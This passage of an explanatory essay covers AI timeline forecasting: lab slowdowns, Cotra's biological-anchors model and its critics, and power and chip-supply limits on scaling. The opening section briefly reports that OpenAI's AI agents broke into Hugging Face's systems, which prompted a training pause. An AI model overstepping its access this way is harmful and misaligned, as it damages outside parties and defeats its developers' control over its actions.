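### Deliberate delay

Dates can also slip because developers choose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

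The August restrictions barely reduced total research computing. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but researchers gave other models 17.2% more chips. That increase offset about 85% of the reduction, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one class of models may therefore barely delay progress unless the limits cover other models too.

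Several leaders have called for broader action. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His essay appeared on the same day as the company's figures on how much AI was helping its researchers (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Amodei made a similar appeal six days later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

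These appeals have shown little sign so far of changing the dates. Amodei wrote his during METR's investigation of Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR later reported that the company's progress had sped up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. A less visible delay may come from moving researchers to safety work. Between January and September, the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, partly because existing staff moved from other research.

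A longer pause across the whole industry could move dates by years, and it would also give forecasters a convenient excuse for missed predictions. The length of the pause limits how much of a delay it can explain. If companies stop for two weeks and a milestone arrives two years late, the pause explains very little of the delay.

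## How is computing power turned into a date?

Forecasters who start from computing power usually estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, project how much developers will be able to afford each year, and pick the first year when developers could afford enough. Hans Moravec used a simple version of this method in 1988, and Ray Kurzweil used another in 2001. The best-known version is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report's median date was about 2050, which many forecasters now think was too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

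### The crossing date

Suppose human-level AI needs *M* times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. Developers reach the requirement after *t* years, when

*M* = *g*ᵗ, which gives *t* = log *M* ÷ log *g*

The table gives the wait in years for a few values.

| Required multiple (*M*) | Growth of 2x a year | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 10x a year |
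|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 40 | 17 | 12 |

The first row also shows that if the true requirement is ten times what a forecaster assumed, the date moves 1.4 years later when effective compute grows fivefold a year, and 3.3 years later when it only doubles. These delays are the same however large the requirement is, so a forecaster can be wrong about it by a factor of ten and still get a useful date. An error in the growth rate is much more serious when compute still has to grow a lot. In the last row, the dates for doubling and fivefold growth are 23 years apart.

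### Matching the speed of the brain

Moravec estimated that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. In his book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a supercomputer reached it in 2008.

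Moravec's book gives 2010 as a date for hardware, and one of its headings puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. People usually quote 2010 as his date for human-level AI, as Yudkowsky does. If 2028 was his real forecast, we don't yet know whether it was right.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's estimate. He still expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, seven years before Moravec's date for a much slower machine, because he projected faster growth in computing power per dollar. Moravec's two dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months, and at that rate a factor of 2,000 should add more than 16 years.

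Both men estimated how fast a computer has to run to do what a brain does. Neither estimate covers the compute needed to train a modern AI. According to Yudkowsky, someone tried to estimate training compute around 2006 by adding up all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. The total was roughly 10⁴³ operations, which made AI seem very far away.

### Cotra's biological anchors

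Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how many FLOP this would take with 2020 algorithms, so she first estimated it using six comparisons with biology, her "biological anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

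| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
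| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | The requirement is far higher than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI had used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020.

The lowest anchor, lifetime, and the highest, evolution, are the simplest. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's computing speed by 32 years and adjusted the result upward. She gave it little weight because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because it implied that a system the size of AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had a good chance of transforming the world. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average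 one computed as fast as a nematode worm.

The three "horizon" anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, take more steps. Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computation as a brain while handling the same amount of data. From this she worked out how many parameters it would have, based on the neural networks of the time, and then how many training examples a network of that size would need. Finally, she decided how long each example would be.

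Cotra called this length the "effective horizon". It is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A second's worth of reading may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but if a model is learning to run a company, it might take months to tell whether a decision was good. The middle values of her three ranges are about half a minute, nine hours and a year. Each step up makes the horizon 1,000 times as long and the median requirement about 300 times as large. She considered the length of the horizon the biggest uncertainty in the report. The effective horizon concerns training, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures finished models.

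### From the anchors to 2050

Cotra then estimated what developers could afford, using three trends:

- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. For the lifetime anchor, she allowed only a hundredfold improvement in total.
- **Prices:** the cost of compute halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
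- **Spending:** after a rapid rise up to 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

If the computing power that algorithms need also halves every two and a half years, the three trends add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The chance that developers can afford training by a given year is the total weight on the compute requirements they can meet by then. For example, once they can afford the equivalent of 10³⁴ FLOP, they have passed the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 30%. The full model spreads each anchor over a range of values around its median, so the probability rises smoothly. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052,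 which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times the compute of GPT-3, and compute growing 2.5-fold a year would reach that level in 29 years, in 2049.

Slower growth would have moved the date much later. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* describes a more conservative version of the forecast in Cotra's report, which assumes that hardware efficiency doubles every three and a half years and can improve at most ten-thousandfold. With these and other cautious assumptions, the forecast reached 50% probability in 2100.

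When Cotra shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many inputs weren't "pinned down well" and asked people not to spread its main graphs on social media.

Two years later, Cotra's own median had moved to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought training with short horizons might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The first two reasons reduce the compute requirement. Switching from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one, for example, cuts it by a factor of 100,000, which equals about 13 years of growth at her original rate.

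### Which inputs were wrong?

Later critics have mostly blamed the growth rate. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on John Crox, who checked the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development and got a median of 2043.

Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about spending and prices, but they had not accounted for training runs also getting longer. Their main mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was 3 times. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had expected. (Cotra's own trends after 2025 imply less than 3.6, so the 3.6 figure probably reflects Davidson's version or the earlier rise in spending.) When Crox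 put the new figures into Davidson's model, the model's forecast date moved to 2030.

The formula can separate the two errors. With the medium-horizon anchor as the requirement, the wait from 2020 is:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6x | 20.6 years |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 12.5 years |
| Everything corrected | 10.7x | 11.2 years |

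Algorithms account for about eight of the nine and a half years.

Cotra took her figure mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on a transformative model.

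This adjustment made the forecast worse, but it accounts for only part of the error. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 1.7 times a year, still far below 3. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while frontier research still had a lot of room for improvement.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of ranges. I think this is the most useful criticism, because it didn't require knowing the correct values. A range wide enough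 to include threefold progress would have given early dates a higher probability than the 10% or less they received.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure pushed forecasts at Open Philanthropy towards later dates, but admits that this is hard to test.

The retrospective also has a weakness, since it treats the corrected model's match with current opinion as evidence of success. That match is incomplete, as the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still have a median of 2050 for a demanding kind of AGI. More importantly, nobody has built a transformative model yet, so Cotra's estimate of the computing power required can't be checked. The data since 2020 show only that developers are approaching that amount faster than she expected.

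The lower anchors are becoming testable. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor little weight. On the same trend, effective compute will reach the short-horizon anchor around 2029.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because METR has found that AI can do tasks lasting hours and AGI still hasn't arrived. It seems to confuse Cotra's effective horizon with METR's time horizon. If developers can train a model to do hours of work using feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

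Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute now give central dates in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models as rigorously as climate models are tested, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks better inputs can't fix the method. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good way to measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. Available computing power is rising and the amount required is falling, so the two will eventually meet, but nobody can chart the amount required.

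Yudkowsky argues that the brain doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because it uses computation so differently from an AI. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks a comparison of computation would look just as silly if we knew how each of them turned computation into intelligence.

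He also thinks an estimate of the computing power needed is more likely to be too high than too low if it is based on today's methods. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so the computing power needed by the most efficient known method can only fall. The error therefore tends to be larger for dates further away.

Cotra's model includes better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubts that a steady halving of the compute requirement describes their improvement properly. By his calculation, her rate implies that algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. A developer with 50 times as much compute should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 using only the techniques of 2006, when researchers were just learning to train networks with several layers. He finds this absurd, and his argument is strong because some inventions make things possible that no affordable amount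 of compute would have achieved before. Cotra did distinguish such breakthroughs from steady progress, but a single yearly rate can't be used to predict when they will happen.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He argued that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra never made, namely that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous network. She argued that by the time developers can afford to build it that way, somebody will probably have built it, by that method or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a "soft upper bound" on the date, since a cheaper method would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

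Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A method that needs a lot of computing power sets an upper bound only if it would work, and he mostly expected a scaled-up GPT to stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten notes that larger models have kept improving in a mostly predictable way and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The biggest change came around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question.

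But if the calculation gives an upper bound, a forecaster's median should be earlier than 2050. Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate because safety testing, regulation and shortages of data could all cause delays that the model left out. She acknowledged weighing many such considerations in her head. Her date of 2050 therefore depended on a judgement that two unmeasured errors, the calculation's overestimate and the omitted delays, would roughly cancel out, and nothing in the model supports that judgement.

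Yudkowsky also found Cotra's date suspicious because it matched "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that every forecast puts AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts don't fit the rule very closely. He added that his own median forecast was 40 years away, while several people who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. This range is a fair defence against the charge that the method always gives 30 years, but it also means the report did little to settle its readers' disagreement.

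In a comment on Cotra's announcement, one admirer of the report sees this flexibility as a strength. They compare her framework to a climate model and argue that people who disagree should change the inputs instead of averaging her date with others. For example, someone who thinks data will be scarcer than compute can raise the requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. This makes disagreements much clearer, but it doesn't make the date more reliable, since the new inputs may be guesses too.

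### Errors in both directions

Moravec's forecast is the clearest case of hardware being ready before the algorithms. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's speed in 2008, four years before deep learning took off, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that if matching a brain's hardware were enough, computers would have matched a spider's vision and agility long ago.

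The same could happen again with training compute. Karnofsky warns on his blog, Cold Takes, that it may be extremely hard to find training data or realistic practice environments for some crucial tasks, and that AI may be unable to learn others even with huge amounts of trial and error. Cotra's model also estimates only when a developer could afford the training run. The system would arrive later, because somebody would still have to decide to pay for the run, build the data centre and get the training to work.

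Algorithms could also improve faster than the forecast assumes. Karnofsky suggests that a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, might let AI learn what people can learn without as much trial and error as Cotra assumed. If a breakthrough cut the computing power required a hundredfold, the date would move five years earlier at her growth rate, or two years at the rate Epoch AI measured. Cotra expected the model to be too optimistic about dates as near as 2025, because a few years is too little time to remove other obstacles. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates as distant as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different route by then.

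Some newer models no longer rely on the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, originally used METR's time horizons to set its requirement.

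## Can electricity and chip supply keep up?

Chip makers and electricity suppliers have kept up with very fast growth so far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At the end of 2026, a shortage of memory chips is holding back growth more than electricity is, although many American data centres are also waiting for grid connections. Electricity could become the tighter limit later in the decade, because AI's power demand has been doubling roughly every year and no supply forecast is high enough for that to continue until 2030.

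### From gigawatts to training runs

We can estimate how much training a given power supply allows by imagining a site that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) and is filled with Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024.

1. **Power per chip.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the other computer hardware, cooling and power distribution brings the total to 1,700 watts, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*
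2. **Number of chips.** One gigawatt divided by 1,700 watts is about 590,000 chips.
3. **Useful speed.** An H100 can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days and used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which works out at 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second, or 40% of the maximum.
4. **Time.** A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.

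The total is 590,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4. This total depends a good deal on the overhead in the first step. At 1,400 watts per chip, the same site would perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Newer chips do more with the same power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing hardware at 946 megawatts (MW). Epoch usually adds 40% for cooling and other overheads at sites like this, which gives 1.32 GW in total, or 1,200 watts for each "H100-equivalent". The results for a 1 GW site are:

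| | H100 | Chips in Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watts per H100-equivalent | 1,700 | 1,200 |
| H100-equivalents at the site | 590,000 | 830,000 |
| FLOP in 100 days, 16-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| FLOP in 100 days, 8-bit numbers | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |

The last row assumes that halving the precision of the numbers doubles the speed, which is roughly true of AI chips.

Recent training runs have been far smaller than this. Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts them at around 10²⁶ FLOP, which a gigawatt of current chips could finish in less than four days. Companies rarely publish the figures, but even a run five times as large would take under three weeks. The size of the biggest sites therefore can't be limiting training runs today. Companies use most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.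 At the three developers for which Epoch has estimates, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending.

### Epoch's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest possible training run under each of four separate limits:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
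| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay inside the computer | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because each training step has to finish before the next can start. Developers can add chips to process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the model very little.

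If compute grows fourfold each year, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that this was probably possible and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate depends heavily on efficiency. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large as Meta's, which needed 27 MW, so it would need 135 GW with the same chips and schedule. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the requirement 24-fold, to about 6 GW.

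Epoch expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest AI company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have 8 GW, slightly more than it needed. Epoch assumed that ordinary services would grow by 8% a year, but existing forecasts went up to about 11%, and at that rate the company would have only 5.5 GW.

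Epoch has since raised its estimates of demand without changing its conclusion. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, it still considered the growth feasible, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and a loss of investor confidence. By July 2026, Ostrovsky thought the largest training runs might need 10 GW by the end of the decade and that AI data centres in the United States might need 100 GW altogether, more than three times the supply Epoch had forecast in 2024.

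Forecasts of supply have risen too. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects additions to American data-centre capacity to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. Even if the 84 GW is the total for all those years, it is well above the 50 GW of growth in Epoch's original calculation.

### How large the build-out is

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 MW, while the city of San Diego uses 800 MW on average. Colossus 2 was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass them all in 2028 with 2,263 MW. Epoch AI estimates many of these figures from satellite pictures of cooling equipment. About one in five of its estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true ranking could be different.

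The record for electric power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven. The records are therefore growing by factors of 2.3 and 3.3 a year. The ratio of these factors, about 1.4, matches the 40% a year by which chips are becoming more efficient.

AI computing power is growing more slowly worldwide than at the largest sites. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had previously grown at a similar pace, 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs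 doubled annually.

By the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity, as much as New York State uses at its peak. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of every kind used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. That is an average of 47 GW over 2024 and 108 GW over 2030. Average use is well below capacity. Epoch AI found that data centres typically use only 40–60% of the power their equipment could draw.

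The agency's projection implies growth of about 15% a year for data centres as a whole, whereas AI's demand has been doubling every year. If half of the 30 GW is in the United States, as Epoch has assumed in its projections, American AI had about 15 GW at the end of 2025. If that kept doubling every year, it would reach 480 GW at the end of 2030, about the average output of all US power stations in 2023. Reaching Ostrovsky's 100 GW would require growth of only 46% a year, so even this high forecast implies a marked slowdown.

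New sites run late, though often by months rather than years. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW, including cooling, the following February. In April 2026, the site had 560,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 0.7 GW at 1,200 watts each. That pace is still fast for a project of this size. The sites Epoch tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW from the start of construction.

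### Why data centres wait for power

The first problem is generating enough electricity. Demand in the United States was flat for about two decades, so power companies had little reason to expand. Demand is now rising in Texas, and ERCOT, the grid operator that supplies 90% of the state's electricity, including Abilene's, forecasts a power shortfall in the summer of 2028, according to the magazine Works in Progress. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand.

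Such forecasts may exaggerate the shortage, because developers sometimes ask for power and then don't build. Wholesale electricity prices in PJM's region were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky reports that some observers instead blame flawed demand forecasts, pointing out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

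Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, while nuclear and hydroelectric plants take much longer. But a gas plant needs turbines, and manufacturers of the largest ones have little left to sell before the end of the decade. Transformers, which change the voltage so that a site can use power from the grid, can take up to two years to arrive. New transmission lines take about ten years and often meet political opposition. A developer can order turbines and transformers at the same time, so the opening date depends on whichever item takes longest.

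Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. The wait for a connection grew from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. Works in Progress calls this the real bottleneck and the debate over gas, nuclear and solar power a distraction. A new power plant of any kind does little for a data centre if the plant can't connect to the grid.

Utilities generally refuse customers they can't supply reliably, so this kind of shortage rarely causes blackouts. Instead, a data centre may wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. Utilities also want more money from developers upfront, so that they aren't left paying for new lines and power plants if a project falls through. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) predicts delays at 50–60% of data-centre projects, but SemiAnalysis, which tracks the industry, thinks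 headlines about delays are often overblown.

Finally, a site needs permission from regulators and some tolerance from its neighbours. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit American construction, though projects there still move faster than in most countries. In Memphis, Musk's company installed gas turbines for its first Colossus data centre, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby rose sharply. In Pennsylvania, Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant next to its site. Two utilities tried to limit it to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs.

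### Can money buy enough power?

Four Epoch researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people thought. Ostrovsky's guide agrees, and expects that supply will "probably" keep up. The main reason is that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can also pay a lot for power.

According to Epoch's 2024 study, an H100 chip cost about $30,000, and building enough gas-fired generation to power it cost between $1,500 and $4,000, depending on whether the plant captured its carbon. Generating the chip's electricity for a training run cost about $2,000 more. So a developer that had to pay for its own power plants would have spent at most 20% more than on the chips alone. Epoch expected this added cost to reach 40% by 2030, because it thought chips' computation per dollar would improve faster than their computation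 per watt. Since then the two have improved at about the same rate, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which suggests that the added cost will stay closer to 20%.

Ordinary electricity is an even smaller expense for a whole site. Data centres in the 2024 study paid about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running 1 GW nonstop would cost about $760 million a year, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of the Abilene site at $32 billion.

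Leaving chips idle for lack of power costs more than paying extra for electricity. Developers stop using a chip for their most advanced models about 3.9 years after its release, so a year in a warehouse wastes about a quarter of that time. For a $30,000 chip, the loss is roughly $7,500, which is more than the $6,000 it costs to build and run enough gas generation to power it. A company with idle chips would therefore benefit from buying almost any power it can get a year sooner.

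Many companies are generating electricity on site. SpaceXAI used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data-centre capacity. It also reports that the shortage of large turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens was much easier to overcome than many had feared, because companies such as Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä sold other kinds of generating equipment.

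Data centres could also use less power when demand peaks. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so most of the time they have spare capacity. If data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW. A cut of that size saves as much energy as shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and that the technical problems are significant. A site with a battery could keep working through some peaks.

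Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. The largest American power station has a capacity of about 7 GW, so a 10 GW run would probably have to be split up this way. In each training step, every site processes part of the text, and then the sites exchange their updates to the model before starting the next step. Epoch considered sites connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Signals would take 110 milliseconds to make the two trips around the loop needed for each exchange. About 240 million steps could still fit into 300 days, enough for a run 300 times as large as the one Epoch projected for 2030.

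The amount of data sent between sites is a bigger problem than the distance between them. With a single 2024 network switch, exchanging the updates to a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, and the largest possible training run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch thought that more and faster switches would raise this to at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with the chips. In 2025 it designed a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

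Critics answer that spending more money can't speed up the supply of electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and judges energy sources by how quickly they can deliver power. But it assumes this constraint from the start and offers little evidence that electricity is scarcer than chips. Works in Progress makes the better case by pointing out that a developer who can pay ten times the normal price for electricity still has to wait in the same queue for a grid connection. Epoch's 2024 study accepted much of this, saying that slow grid connections made it unclear how far supply could grow even with heavy investment.

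On-site gas weakens the critics' argument but doesn't fully answer it. A company that generates its own power doesn't have to wait in the queue, but its plants can provoke opposition, as in Memphis, and they need gas pipelines, which the head of the utility NextEra has named as a possible obstacle. Whether supply can keep up also depends on how much power AI needs. Between 2000 and 2010, the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas-fired capacity a year. Repeating that from 2027 to 2030 would add 100 GW, as much as Ostrovsky's entire projection for American AI. That looks achievable, but the 480 GW that yearly doubling would require doesn't.

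### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Chip production has its own bottlenecks. An AI chip consists of logic, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic running. A process called advanced packaging joins them on a thin layer of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Whichever of logic, memory or packaging is scarcest limits how fast chip output can grow.

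Packaging was the scarcest input for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) were using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity during 2025, and memory became the main shortage. By the second half of the year, the four designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch reports that the shortage is expected to last through 2027.

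Memory is in short supply partly because each new AI chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as its earlier H200. HBM's share of a chip's component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025. HBM also takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary computer memory, so producing more of it leaves less memory for phones, cars and games consoles. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron can supply only about half to two-thirds of what it expects its main customers to want. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

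Logic has been easier to obtain because phones and ordinary computers use the same factories. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. That will become harder as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to a newer manufacturing process and AI takes a larger share of the most advanced capacity. Expanding that capacity requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

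Evidence from late 2026 suggests that memory is a tighter limit worldwide than electricity. Companies say they want more chips than they can get. If electricity were the main limit, they would have many chips they couldn't power and would be cutting their orders. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it ships for Google between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. At 1,200 watts per H100-equivalent, one quarter's shipments would need about 2.4 GW, and Google would be unlikely to take that many if it expected to lack the power to run most of them.

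That evidence is indirect and concerns the world market. A developer in Virginia or Texas may have all its chips and still be waiting for grid power. The memory shortage also doesn't refute Epoch's expectation that power will run short first, because that expectation was about a single training run in 2030. If memory makers catch up with demand after 2027 and Texas reaches its forecast power shortfall in 2028, electricity could well become the tighter limit.

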